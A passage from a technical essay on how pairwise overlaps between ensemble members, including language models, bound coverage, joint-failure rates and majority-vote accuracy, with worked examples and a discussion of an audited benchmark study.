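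Three mutually independent members with the same accuracy would overlap by 0.16 and have coverage of 0.784. Group A has lower coverage than this even though the correlation between its members is slightly negative (−0.04), while Group B has higher coverage with a positive correlation (0.17). Double faults are also less frequent in Group A (0.35) than in Group B (0.40), despite Group A's lower coverage.

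At fixed accuracies, less overlap raises both the minimum coverage that S1 and S2 guarantee and the maximum they allow, S1 − 2·S2/n. Overlaps like Group A's are compatible with any coverage from 0.75 to 0.90, and overlaps like Group B's with any coverage from 0.60 to 0.80. Group B nevertheless covers more, because its coverage is 0.80, the top of its range, while Group A's is 0.75, the bottom of its range. A manager who knew only the overlaps and wanted the best guarantee would still be right to choose Group A, but

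couldn't infer from the overlaps which group covers more.

Less overlap guarantees at least as much coverage if the difference in overlap is large enough. When two groups of n members have the same S1 and one group's S2 is no more than 2/n of the other's, its minimum coverage is at least the other's maximum. For three members this fraction is two thirds, so overlaps of 0.133 or less would have guaranteed at least Group B's coverage of 0.80. For ten members the fraction is one fifth.

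The same confusion between a bound and the quantity it bounds occurs with other inequalities. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) considers several roles that each answer a question and then take a majority vote. The proof assumes that all roles have the same accuracy, above one half, and that all pairs have the same correlation. It then uses Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity falls far below its average, to put an upper bound on the vote's error. This bound falls as the correlation falls, and the proof concludes that diversity is therefore "improving majority-vote accuracy". That doesn't follow, because the error itself can rise while its upper bound falls.

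### Where the bound is uninformative

For three mutually independent members who are each right 80% of the time, S1 is 2.4 and S2 is 3 × 0.64 = 1.92, so the lower bound on coverage is 0.48. This is less than the 0.8 that one member achieves alone, and about half the actual coverage of 0.992. The bound is low because accurate members must overlap a great deal, even when they are independent.

Weak members run into the same trouble once there are enough of them. Suppose n independent members are each right with probability p. Adding one more raises S1 by p and S2 by n·p², so the bound changes by p − n·p². This is positive while n is less than 1/p, zero when n equals 1/p and negative after that. If 1/p is a whole number, the bound therefore peaks at 1/p members. There S1 is 1 and S2 is (1 − p)/2, so the bound is (1 + p)/2, and no number of further members can raise it. (If 1/p is not whole,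 the peak can be higher, but by no more than p²/8.)

| Independent members, each right 10% of the time | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 21 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 − S2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | −1.35 |
| Coverage | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The bound peaks at 0.55 with ten members and falls to zero with 21, even though coverage is then 0.89. So when members are rarely right, S1 − S2 never guarantees coverage of much more than half of the cases, however large and independent the team is. The Dawson–Sankoff bound, which uses the same two sums, gives 0.70 for the 21 members.

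### When a new member raises the bound

The same calculation works for members of any accuracy and any dependence. A new member with accuracy p raises S1 by p, and raises S2 by the sum of the new member's overlaps with everyone already in the ensemble. The bound therefore rises only if

p > sum of the new member's overlaps with the others.

Dividing both sides by p shows that, on the cases the new member gets right, the average number of existing members who are also right must be less than one.

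Coverage itself rises by the probability that the new member is right and everyone else is wrong, and this is never negative. To find it, subtract from p the probability that the new member and at least one other are both right. By the union bound, that probability is at most the sum of the new member's overlaps, and it is at least the largest of them. So

p − (sum of the overlaps) ≤ gain in coverage ≤ p − (largest overlap).

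The new member certainly adds coverage when the condition holds, and may still add a lot when it fails. Suppose a sixth reviewer, who also catches 10% of the faults, joins the five reviewers. If the newcomer's overlap with each of them is 1% of the faults, the gain is between 5 and 9 percentage points. If each overlap is 5%, the overlaps add up to 25%, which is more than the newcomer's own 10%, so the condition fails and the gain is between 0 and 5 points.

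Adding a member can raise coverage while lowering the Bonferroni bound, S1 − S2. Three independent members who are each right 40% of the time have a bound of 0.72. If a member who is always right joins them, coverage becomes 100%, but S1 rises to 2.2 and S2 to 1.68, so the bound drops to 0.52. Admitting members only when they raise the bound would therefore exclude this one.

Kounias's method of leaving members out solves this, since the perfect member alone gives a bound of 1. The Gallot–Kounias bound, which gives each member an adjustable weight, does not require leaving any out. Yang and colleagues prove that adding a member never lowers this bound.

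### Trading accuracy for diversity

The argument from diversity holds the members' accuracies fixed, but people who assemble an ensemble usually have to choose between members of different accuracy. Low overlap is a poor guide to that choice, because a member that is never right has zero overlap with the others.

Suppose one member is right 80% of the time and there are three candidates for a second place.

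| Candidate | Accuracy | Overlap with the first member | Right when the first is wrong | Coverage of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Ben | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Carla | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.86 |

Ben is less accurate than Anna but a much better partner, because he is right on most of the cases that the first member gets wrong. Carla has the least overlap but is the worst choice, as her overlap is low because she is wrong so often. For a pair, S1 − S2 is exactly the probability that at least one member is right, so a less accurate partner is the better choice if the overlap falls by more than the accuracy does.

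*Picking Winners in Daily Fantasy Sports Using Integer Programming* (Hunter, Vielma and Zaman, 2016) describes this trade-off for contests in which nearly all the money goes to the top entry. Someone who submits many entries wants at least one of them to win. Slightly weaker entries that are less correlated can make a better set than entries that each have a high chance of winning, because they cover more outcomes.

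If all the candidates are mutually independent, coverage is one minus the product of the members' error rates. The best group of a given size is then the most accurate members, as *Picking Winners* (2017) points out in a study of how to choose start-ups to invest in. A less accurate member can therefore be the better choice only when the candidates are dependent. In general, finding the group with the highest coverage is NP-hard, but a greedy method, which at each step adds whichever member raises coverage most, always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. This method needs the actual gain in coverage at each step, and once the group has two members, pairwise overlaps give only a range for that gain.

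Drawing several answers from the same language model involves a similar trade-off. The simplest way to make the answers more varied is to raise the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, but each answer may then become less accurate. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (Helcig and Jaggi, 2026) presents a more targeted method. The model writes ten answers side by side, filling in the words of each in any order. When some answers already have a word (or piece of a word) at a given position, the method lowers that word's score at the same position in the others.

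The test used 600 school-level maths problems, with five runs of each method. A single answer from the lower-overlap method was right 68.2% of the time, compared with 70.0% for independently drawn answers. But at least one of its ten answers was right on 93.5% of the problems, compared with 89.7% for ten independent answers.

### What coordinated sampling can gain

One can also coordinate samples without changing how often each one is right. The union bound then limits how much this can raise the chance that at least one is right.

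Take one question and K samples with success rates p₁, …, p_K that add up to s. The highest possible coverage is s, or 1 if s is more than 1. Independent samples have coverage of 1 − (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − p_K). Helcig and Jaggi prove that the difference between the two is at most

(1 − 1/K)^K,

which is 0.25 for two samples and 0.349 for ten, and approaches 1/e ≈ 0.368 from below as K grows.

The proof uses the fact that, for a given s, the product of the K failure rates is largest when the rates are equal, so it is at most (1 − s/K)^K. If s is 1 or less, the difference is at most s − 1 + (1 − s/K)^K. This bound never decreases as s grows, so it is largest at s = 1, where it equals (1 − 1/K)^K. If s is more than 1, the highest possible coverage is 1, so the difference is the product itself, which is less than (1 − 1/K)^K.

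Coordination can add this much coverage only when each sample succeeds with probability exactly 1/K. Ten independent samples that each succeed half of the time already have 99.9% coverage, so coordination can add only 0.1 percentage points. The limit on this gain holds for every question, so it also holds for the average over a set of questions. A method that exceeds the limit must have changed the samples' success rates.

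*QuasiMoTTo* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) presents a sampler that gets close to the highest possible coverage. The model's possible answers can be laid out as stretches of a line of length 1, each as long as the answer's probability. Drawing one answer then means picking a random point on the line, and drawing k independent answers means picking k points independently. The best version of the sampler instead spaces k points equally and shifts them all by the same random amount, with any point that runs off the end continuing from the start. The equal spacing keeps the points from bunching together, and each point is still equally likely to land anywhere, so each drawn answer is right exactly as often as with independent draws.

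If the right answers form a single stretch no longer than 1/k, two points never land in it at once, so every overlap is zero. Coverage is then exactly k times the success rate, which is the union bound. The argument from diversity is sound in this case, because the lower bound S1 − S2 equals the upper bound S1 when S2 is zero. If the right answers lie in several places along the line, two points can both land on right answers, and coverage may fall short of the union bound.

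Li and colleagues tested the sampler on arithmetic puzzles, mazes, Sudoku and a pattern-completion task. It needed 25% to 47% fewer samples than independent sampling to reach the same coverage, and its coverage was close to the union bound. The models had only about one or two billion parameters, and the answers were short. Li and colleagues note that for long chains of reasoning, someone would first have to define when different texts count as the same solution.

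Coverage can change while every pairwise overlap stays the same, as with the two extreme teams of reviewers. Suppose ten samples are each right 10% of the time, and any two are both right 1% of the time, as independence implies. If all ten are right together 1% of the time and each is right alone another 9% of the time, coverage is 91%. If instead each of the 45 pairs is right together in its own 1% of cases, and each sample is right alone in another 1%, coverage is 55%. If the samples are mutually independent, coverage is 65%.

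*Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization* (2009) defines the *correlation gap* as the ratio between the expected cost under the worst possible dependence and the expected cost under independence. For coverage, where high values are good, the corresponding ratio of the best dependence to independence is at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, so mutual independence loses at most 37% of the best possible coverage. Ramachandra (2026), in *Dimension Dependent Correlation Gap Bounds under Restricted Independence*, reports an earlier proof that pairwise independence need not lose more than a quarter if the dependence among triples and larger groups can be chosen to maximize coverage. Ramachandra also proves that this advantage can disappear for a wider class of measures, in which each new success adds less the more successes there already are. For these measures, the worst loss under pairwise independence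 approaches 37% as the number of events grows.

### Published uses of the Bonferroni expansion

Hunter and colleagues maximise S1 − S2 directly. They apply this to daily fantasy hockey, in which people submit line-ups of real players and score points for what those players do that day. The chance that at least one of many line-ups wins is hard to calculate, but the chance that two given line-ups both win is much easier to calculate.

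The justification for the substitution is a theorem that assumes wins are rare and only weakly dependent. The theorem defines p so that the probability that none of k entries wins is (1 − p)^k, and it requires kp to be less than 1/2. It also requires that, for any particular group of l entries, the probability that these and no others win is at most c·p^l, where the constant c measures dependence. Under these conditions, S1 − S2 is too low by at most 20c(kp)³. For three independent entries that each win 1% of the time, c is 1, S1 − S2 is 0.029700 and the true probability is 0.029701. For three identical entries that each win 1% of the time, S1 − S2 is 0, the true probability is 0.01 and c is about 270,000. The theorem's limit on the error is then 5.4, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

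They drew rules from S1 − S2 instead of maximising it directly. Following these rules, they built line-ups one at a time, each with the highest expected score they could find, subject to a lower limit on its variance and an upper limit on its covariance with the earlier line-ups. These line-ups finished in the top ten several times in contests with thousands of entries. Those results are good evidence for the rules, but they do not test how closely S1 − S2 tracks the chance of winning.

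Liu and Etesami (2025), in *Online Mixture of Experts*, use the expansion to analyse a weighted majority vote among language models whose accuracies their algorithm must learn as it runs. A majority can be right only if at least one member is, so they use S1 as an upper bound on the vote's accuracy. This bound is valid but rarely informative, since three members with 80% accuracy give an S1 of 2.4, above the maximum possible accuracy of 1. They also need to bound how much the vote's accuracy changes when the estimates of the members' accuracies change. To do this, they assume that the members are independent and that the higher-order terms of the expansion cancel out, and they report that the resulting inequality held in every configuration they tested.

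The second assumption seems unnecessary. If the members are independent, a change in one member's accuracy affects the vote only on cases where that member's vote is decisive, so the vote's accuracy can't change by more than the member's own accuracy does. Either way, this use of the expansion doesn't support the argument from diversity, because independence fixes every overlap.

### Recognising the right answer

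High coverage is useful only if someone can tell which answer is right. If one member answers "yes" to every yes-or-no question and another always answers "no", they are never right together, their accuracies add up to 1, and their coverage is 100%. This pair has the least possible overlap, but its answers contain no information about the questions.

Guessing produces high coverage in multiple-choice tests too. With four options, ten random guesses include the right one 94.4% of the time. For this reason, Helcig and Jaggi left coverage out of their results for a four-option test.

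*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) uses the name "oracle" for an imaginary method that is right whenever any member is, and warns that it is "not a real aggregator". Real methods can fall well short of it. In Helcig and Jaggi's test on maths problems, the most common of the ten answers was right 79.1% of the time, although at least one of the ten was right 93.5% of the time. With independently drawn answers, the figures were 77.1% and 89.7%. The chance that at least one answer was right was therefore 3.8 points higher than with independent draws, but the accuracy of the most common answer was only about 2 points higher.

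The gap between coverage and accuracy closes when answers are easy to check. A computer can verify a completed Sudoku grid or a path through a maze, and a fantasy contest identifies the winner by scoring every line-up. A reviewer who finds a fault in a document can usually point to it, and a colleague can confirm it. Without such a check, accuracy equals coverage multiplied by the probability that the selection method picks a right answer when there is one. The overlaps between the members' successes do not determine that probability.

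## Can pairwise overlaps show how often all members fail together?

No method of selection helps on a case where every member is wrong, because there is no right answer to select. For a group of safeguards, the all-wrong rate may be the figure that matters most, since harm gets through when all of them fail at once. People often report only error rates and pairwise correlations, and for two members these are enough. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study pairs of language models that judge the same claims. If the error rates are e₁ and e₂ and the correlation between the errors is ρ, then

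double fault = e₁e₂ + ρ × √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂)).

This is the definition of correlation, solved for the overlap, so ρ and the two error rates determine the double fault exactly. With error rates of 10% and 5%, the double fault is 0.5% if the errors are independent and 5% if the first member makes every error that the second makes.

With three members, something does.

### Three members with two different all-wrong rates

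Suppose three members are each right half the time and any two of them are independent. Both groups below fit this description, and so do three mutually independent members. When exactly one member is right, it is equally likely to be any of the three, and when exactly two are right, they are equally likely to be any pair.

| Share of cases on which | none is right | one is right | two are right | all are right |
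|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group C | 25% | 0 | 75% | 0 |
| Group D | 0 | 75% | 0 | 25% |
| Mutually independent members | 12.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% |

Groups C and D are the two-coin examples again. Group C is Bernstein's, and Group D replaces the third event with "the coins land alike". In both groups, each pair of members fails together on 25% of cases, as it would if failures were independent. The groups also have identical accuracies, correlations and double faults. But all the members of Group C fail together on a quarter of cases, while those of Group D never do, so no formula that uses only single and pairwise figures can give the correct rate for both groups.

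Inclusion–exclusion shows what the pairs leave open. For three members, the all-wrong rate is 1 − S1 + S2 − S3, and S3 is the probability that all three are right. So

all-wrong rate + all-right rate = 1 − S1 + S2.

The pairwise figures fix this sum at 25% in every row of the table, but they don't determine how it divides between the two.

More coins give larger groups. Three coins form seven non-empty sets. For each set, one member is right exactly when an odd number of its coins land heads. Each member is right half the time, and any two are independent. All seven are wrong only when all three coins land tails, which happens 12.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for seven mutually independent members. Ten coins give 1,023 members in the same way, and all of them are wrong in one case in 1,024. If they were mutually independent, that probability would have more than 300 zeros after the decimal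 point.

### What pairwise independence does guarantee

Pairwise independence still limits coverage to some extent. Let p be the accuracy of the most accurate member and s the sum of all the other members' accuracies. Ramachandra and Natarajan (2022), in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, prove that the sharp upper bound is

coverage ≤ p + (1 − p) × s, or 1 if s is more than 1.

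This is Kounias's best-star bound, with the most accurate member at the centre of the star. The bound was already known to be valid, and the new result is that some pairwise independent group always attains it. For a group to attain it when s is at most 1, the other members must never be right together on a case that the best member gets wrong, so all of their overlap must fall within the cases that the best member gets right. Within those cases, members i and j must be right with probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ, and both must be right with probability pᵢpⱼ/p, which is more than independence would give. Ramachandra and Natarajan show that events with these overlaps always exist, although most tables of overlaps that one might write down are impossible.

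For the five reviewers with 1% overlaps, the sharp bound gives 46%, the same as S1 − 2·S2/n. The plain union bound is at most 4/3 times the sharp bound, so pairwise independent members need not lose more than a quarter of the best possible coverage. If p + s is at most 1, the two bounds differ by p × s. For a given S1 = p + s, this product is largest when p and s are equal, at S1²/4. The sharp bound is therefore at least S1 × (1 − S1/4), which is at least three quarters of S1. A similar argument covers sums above 1. Two independent members who are each right half of the time reach the factor of 4/3, because the union bound is 100% and their coverage is 75%.

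The result also implies that pairwise independent members are all wrong in at least (1 − p)(1 − s) of cases, though this lower bound is zero if s is more than 1. With accurate members, s soon exceeds 1, so pairwise independence cannot rule out that at least one member is right in every case.

The highest possible all-wrong rate is the more worrying limit. For members with equal accuracy, Ramachandra and Natarajan prove that an older formula by Boros and Prékopa gives this limit exactly. Ten pairwise independent members who are each right 80% of the time can all be wrong on as many as 2.2% of cases. If they were mutually independent, they would all be wrong on one case in ten million.

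Adding members improves this guarantee slowly. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, n pairwise independent members with error rate e are all wrong at most e/(e + n(1 − e)) of the time. Doubling the number of members roughly halves this bound. If the members were mutually independent, doubling their number would square the all-wrong rate, for example from one in ten million to one in a hundred trillion.

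### A common cause

The coin examples are contrived, but an ordinary situation has the same effect. Suppose ten reviewers read the same scan of each document, and 5% of the faults are on pages the scanner skipped. All ten reviewers miss those faults, and each also misses 15% of the remaining faults, independently of the others.

One reviewer's error rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.15, or 19.25%. Two reviewers both miss a fault with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.15², or 7.14%, so the correlation is

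(0.0714 − 0.1925²)/(0.1925 × 0.8075) ≈ 0.22.

Faults missed by all ten reviewers make up 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.15¹⁰ = 5.0% of the total, even though the correlation is only 0.22. If the reviewers were mutually independent with the same error rate, they would all miss about 7 faults in 100 million. Hiring more reviewers can't bring the all-wrong rate below 5%, since none of them would see the skipped pages either.

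One might hope to do better by fitting a model to the measured correlation instead of assuming independence. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, uses a model of this kind for panels of language models. Each question has its own probability p that a member gets it right, and given p, the members succeed or fail independently. The values of p follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The members' average accuracy a and correlation ρ determine the curve, and for M members the all-wrong rate is the product

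((1 − a)k + j)/(k + j), multiplied over j = 0, 1, …, M − 1, where k = 1/ρ − 1.

With the reviewers' accuracy and correlation, the formula gives the third row below.

| All-wrong rate for | 2 members | 3 members | 5 members | 10 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause on 5% of cases | 7.14% | 5.32% | 5.01% | 5.00% |
| Mutual independence | 3.71% | 0.71% | 0.03% | 0.000007% |
| Beta model fitted to the pairs | 7.14% | 3.46% | 1.21% | 0.24% |

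The fitted model is necessarily exact for two members, but its estimate is too low by a factor of about 21 for ten members and more than 100 for 20.

This happens because the fitted curve allows for very hard questions but not impossible ones. Each extra member has some chance of answering even the hardest question correctly, so the predicted all-wrong rate keeps falling toward zero as members are added. In contrast, faults on pages that every reader skips stay missed, however many readers there are.

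Those faults are also hard to notice in small groups. They account for 26% of one reviewer's misses, 70% of the misses that two reviewers share, 94% of those that three share, and nearly all of those that ten share. Many of the misses that a pair shares are still ordinary coincidences, and the model attributes the whole excess to differences in question difficulty. As the group grows, the coincidences disappear and the common cause remains, so the gap between the model's estimate and the true rate widens.

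Under the bounds from the earlier sections, ten members with exactly these accuracies and overlaps could all be wrong on anywhere from 0 to 6.4% of cases. The upper limit falls toward 5% as the group grows, so in a very large group this common cause is the worst arrangement consistent with the pairwise figures. Pairwise figures can therefore give a useful upper limit on joint failure, even though they can't show whether it ever happens.

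Real panels don't always have such a floor. Liu tested four models from different developers on seven benchmarks and measured how often all four gave the same wrong answer. Liu predicted this rate by multiplying the formula's all-wrong rate by the measured chance that the wrong answers coincide. The average prediction error was 0.9 percentage points. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the predicted and measured rates were both 3.0%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test with ten options per question, the predicted rate was 15.5% and the measured rate was 14.3%. The largest relative error among the non-zero rates was on olympiad mathematics, where the predicted rate was 2.2% and the measured rate was 4.0%.

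This is decent support for the model in groups of four, with two reservations. The prediction uses the measured coincidence rate, so an error in the predicted all-wrong rate could partly cancel out. Also, the panel's most common answer was right on only 37% of the GPQA questions, while the best model in a larger pool that included three of the same four models scored 85% on the same test. Some of the shared errors may have come from how the panel answered or how the grader read its answers.

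### A ceiling on routing and voting

That larger pool comes from *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (Chen, 2026), which tried to measure the all-wrong rate directly by putting the same questions to 67 language models from 21 providers. The first version, from June 2026, reported that all 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics questions. An audit has since reduced that count to zero, so the original empirical claim no longer holds, though the paper's theory does not depend on it.

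The theory starts from a ceiling. A *router* sends each question to one model. A *cascade* asks a cheap model first and passes the question to a stronger one if the first seems unsure. A vote returns the answer that most models gave. All three return some member's answer, so all three are wrong whenever every member is wrong. Their accuracy can't exceed coverage, which a perfect router (the "oracle" mentioned earlier) would reach. The most that any such method can gain over the best single model is therefore

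(best model's error rate) − (all-wrong rate).

This ceiling doesn't apply to a system that writes a new answer after reading several drafts, because it can be right when every draft is wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an example of this ceiling. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the benchmark's questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%, so a perfect router could have gained 7.9 percentage points over that model. A majority vote of the 15 models scored 84.3%, which is 6.2 points below the best model and 14.1 points below the ceiling.

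Chen then proves that pairwise correlation does not determine the all-wrong rate, using the same two distributions as Groups C and D. Adding independent members to both groups extends the proof to any larger size. Chen presents this as a classical fact. A further proposition generalises the skipped-pages example. If all members fail together on a fixed share of cases and otherwise fail independently, a standard model fitted to the pairs underestimates the all-wrong rate by a factor that increases without limit as the group grows.

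The standard model in that proposition is a *single-factor Gaussian copula*, in which each member has a hidden score on each question. The score combines a part shared by all members with a part specific to that member, both normally distributed. The member is wrong when its score falls below a threshold. One chooses the size of the shared part so that the model reproduces the measured double faults. The model has the same weakness as the Beta model, because each member still has some chance of being right whatever the value of the shared part.

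The model uses the correlation between hidden scores, called the *tetrachoric* correlation, which is usually larger than the correlation between right-or-wrong results. In the June data for mathematics, the tetrachoric correlation was 0.78 and the other was 0.53. If someone put 0.53 into the model, it would predict an all-wrong rate of 0.16%, while the correct fit predicts 2.1%. Much of the model's apparent failure would then come from using the wrong correlation.

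### The seventeen questions

Chen's pool ranged from flagship models at $30 per million output tokens to small ones at $0.03. Each model answered each question once, at temperature 0, and a program graded the answers on most tests. The main test was MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. All 67 models had answered 330 of them.

The results in the June version looked like a clear case of a shared blind spot. All 67 models failed the same 17 questions, a rate of 5.2%, which was about two and a half times the 2.1% that the Gaussian model predicted. Fitting the Gaussian model to all 2,211 pairs separately raised the prediction only to 2.3%. The gap also grew with the size of the group, as the proposition implies. In random selections from the pool, the measured rate matched the prediction for groups of two, and the ratio of measured to predicted rose steadily to 2.5 for all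 67.

Chen audited the 17 questions that all the models appeared to fail and found grading defects in 16, such as a reference answer of "x=5" or "864 inches²" that the grading program could not match to any response. In the remaining question, a model's answer had been cut off. The corrected count is 0 joint failures in 330 questions, which is still compatible with a true rate of around 1%.

The other tests went the same way.

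| Questions that every model got wrong | June 2026 | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 | 0 of 330 |
| MATH-Hard (harder problems of the same kind) | 13 of 298 | 0 |
| Competition programming, 18 models | 5 of 63 | 0 |
| GPQA, multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 0 |
| GPQA without the options, 18 models | 10 of 79 | 0 of 54 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1 of 124 | 1 of 124 |

For programming, the correction was to use special checkers for problems with more than one correct output. For GPQA, most of the ten questions made no sense without the answer options. For example, a question that asks which of the following statements is true can't be answered without the statements. Chen screened for questions that can stand alone, and for each of the 54 that passed, at least one model answered correctly. This result counts an answer as right if a majority of five language-model judges accept it. If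 all five must accept it, every model fails four of the questions. The one MMLU-Pro question remains after the audit, but raters who did not know the results judged it ambiguous.

### What remains of the study

The ceiling and the proofs still hold because they are mathematical results. The claim that current models share blind spots in mathematics and programming no longer has evidence to support it. Neither does a conclusion that the June version called decisive, that open-ended questions produce joint failures and multiple-choice questions don't. That conclusion rested on the difference between 10 of 79 and zero, which disappears under the main grading rule.

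The possible gain has also shrunk. In June, the best model scored 83.6% on MATH-500, and a perfect router would have added 11.2 points. After the audit, the best model scores 98.8%, and a perfect router would add 1.2 points. The best score rose by 15 points, but the 17 questions make up only 5% of the test, so the corrections must have affected many questions that some models originally got right.

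Other June results are harder to judge. On multiple-choice GPQA, the best model scored 84.6% and each question was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models, so a perfect router could gain 15.4 points. This result probably stands, because multiple-choice answers are easy to grade and the number of questions that every model missed is still zero. The June version also tested all 455 possible trios from 15 models. On hard questions, a majority vote scored on average 10 points below the trio's best member. In another comparison, three models of similar accuracy beat three samples from the single best model by 2.7 points. Chen's September update does not revisit the trio result or this comparison. The comparison used MMLU-Pro, where the audit changed nothing, but its weaker repetition on MATH-500 used questions from the test with the faulty grading, and it would be unwise to rely on that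 repetition until somebody regrades it.

The zeros for the full pool of 67 models do not imply zeros for smaller ensembles drawn from it. Adding a member can only lower the all-wrong rate or leave it unchanged, so the pool's rate is the minimum for any such ensemble. Three or four models may well all fail on questions that another model in the pool answers correctly.

Chen's mistake also illustrates the theory. A bad reference answer is a perfect common cause, since it causes every model to be marked wrong, however able the model is. The 16 defective questions were 4.8% of the test, almost the same share as the skipped pages. The Gaussian model missed them, and the gap grew with the number of models, for the reason given above. So the statistical pattern was evidence of a common cause, but it couldn't show whether the cause lay in the models or in the answer key.

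### Checking the failures that everyone shares

Defective questions are common enough that one should expect this problem. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) looks for questions whose statistics fall outside the range expected of a sound question and passes them to experts. Across nine widely used benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions it flagged were defective. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, an account of the same work, describes one benchmark where the correct answer was "$5" but the grader rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". The researchers looked for questions that unusually many models failed, and a question that every model failed is the extreme case.

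As an ensemble grows, its members all fail together on fewer sound questions, but the defective questions remain, so they make up a larger share of the all-wrong questions. A question that all 67 models get wrong is therefore more likely to be defective than one that all members of a three-model ensemble get wrong. Someone has to read the all-wrong questions to find the defective ones, which is not much work when there are 17.

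The same doubt applies to the Colombian law benchmark, where all 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* attributes this to shared misconceptions, which is plausible for questions with a tempting wrong option. But capable models would also agree on one "wrong" option if the answer key were mistaken, and the percentages alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

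Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some joint failures without an answer key. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72", and ask each model about the two separately. Exactly one of the claims is true, so a model that accepts both is wrong about one of them. If two or more models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is false.

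Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. If they both also accept the true claim in six of those ten, the method certifies a double fault of at least 6%, while the actual figure is 10%. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true claim, so its answers are consistent and the method can't detect the shared error. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models of various sizes and, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, found that the method certified between 30% and 78% of the errors that pairs of models shared in their written answers. The method gives only a lower bound and needs claims with a clear opposite, but a faulty reference answer can't inflate the bound.

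## What do overlaps say about a majority vote?

A right answer that only one member gives counts toward coverage, but it loses a majority vote. The accuracy of the vote is the probability that more than half of the members are right. (With more than two possible answers, a right minority can also win if the wrong members disagree with each other, so this probability is then a lower bound on how often the most common answer is right.) To avoid ties, the groups below have an odd number of members.

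### Three members

A majority vote of three members is wrong when at least two of them are wrong, so at least one of the three pairs has a double fault. By the union bound, the vote's error rate is at most the sum of the three pairs' double-fault rates.

The exact value is also easy to find. Any two of the pairs include all three members, so two double faults happen together only when everyone is wrong. Inclusion–exclusion then subtracts the all-wrong rate three times and adds it back once, which gives

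majority accuracy = 1 − (sum of the three double faults) + 2 × (all-wrong rate).

The all-wrong rate has a plus sign because the total of double faults is held fixed. A case on which all three members are wrong accounts for three double faults, one for each pair, while a case on which exactly two are wrong accounts for only one. The vote loses one case either way, so it loses fewer cases when the same double faults fall on fewer cases. Each extra percentage point of all-wrong rate adds two points to the vote's accuracy and takes one point from coverage. Groups C and D are both pairwise independent, but the vote is right 75% of the time in Group C, with 75% coverage, and 25% of the time in Group D, with 100% coverage.

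The argument from diversity therefore fails for votes as well as for coverage. In both groups below, each member is right 70% of the time.

| | Group E | Group F |
|---|---|---|
| Double fault of each pair | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Correlation | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Probability that all three are wrong | 0 | 0.15 |
| Probability that exactly two are wrong | 0.30 | 0 |
| Probability that exactly one is wrong | 0.30 | 0.45 |
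| Coverage | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| **Majority accuracy** | **0.70** | **0.85** |

Group E's errors overlap much less than Group F's, but its vote is wrong twice as often and does no better than a single member. Given their double faults, Group E's majority accuracy could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.90, and Group F's anywhere from 0.55 to 0.85. Less overlap raises both ends of the range, as it did for coverage, but Group E's accuracy is 0.70, the bottom of its range, while Group F's is 0.85, the top of its range.

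### What accuracy alone allows

Suppose three members each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, giving 180 right answers in total. A majority vote is right on a question only if at least two members are, so it can be right on at most 90 questions. It reaches 90 if exactly two members are right on each of those questions and none is right on the other ten.

The vote does worst when as many right answers as possible are wasted. At most one member is right on a question the vote loses, and at most three are right on a question it wins. If the vote wins M questions, then 3M + (100 − M) must be at least 180, the total number of right answers, so M is at least 40. The vote wins only 40 if all three members are right on 40 questions and exactly one is right on each of the other 60.

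Majority accuracy can thus be anywhere from 40% to 90%, compared with 64.8% for mutually independent members. Ludmila Kuncheva and colleagues published limits of this kind in 2003. Coverage is 90% in the arrangement with the highest majority accuracy and 100% in the one with the lowest.

Knowing the overlaps narrows the range only slightly. If the three members are pairwise independent, each double fault is 0.16 and the all-wrong rate can be anything from 0 to 0.16. The vote's accuracy is then between 52% and 84%, by the identity above. A vote among pairwise independent members that are each better than chance can therefore be less accurate than any one of them.

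For n members with error rate e, the same counting shows that the vote's error rate is at most 2ne/(n + 1), or 1 if that is smaller. This bound approaches 2e as the group grows. With a full table of overlaps, Hailperin's linear program gives the sharp limits on the vote's error rate, as it does for coverage.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic case for majority voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *More, better or different?* (Arrhenius and Markström, 2024) states it for an odd number of independent jurors who are each right with the same probability p, where p is more than 1/2 and less than 1. The probability that the majority is right rises as jurors are added and tends to 1. If p is 60%, the vote is right 65% of the time with three jurors, 75% with 11 and about 98% with 101. If p is less than 1/2, adding jurors lowers the vote's accuracy, which tends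 to 0.

Even if some jurors are better than others, the vote's accuracy still tends to 1 as the jury grows, provided the jurors are independent and their average accuracy stays above 1/2 by a fixed margin. For a given average above 1/2, the vote is least accurate when all jurors are equally accurate. Arrhenius and Markström warn against reading this as an argument for diversity. With an average of 0.7, the best three-person jury has accuracies of 1, 1 and 0.1, and it always reaches the right verdict because its two infallible members form a majority.

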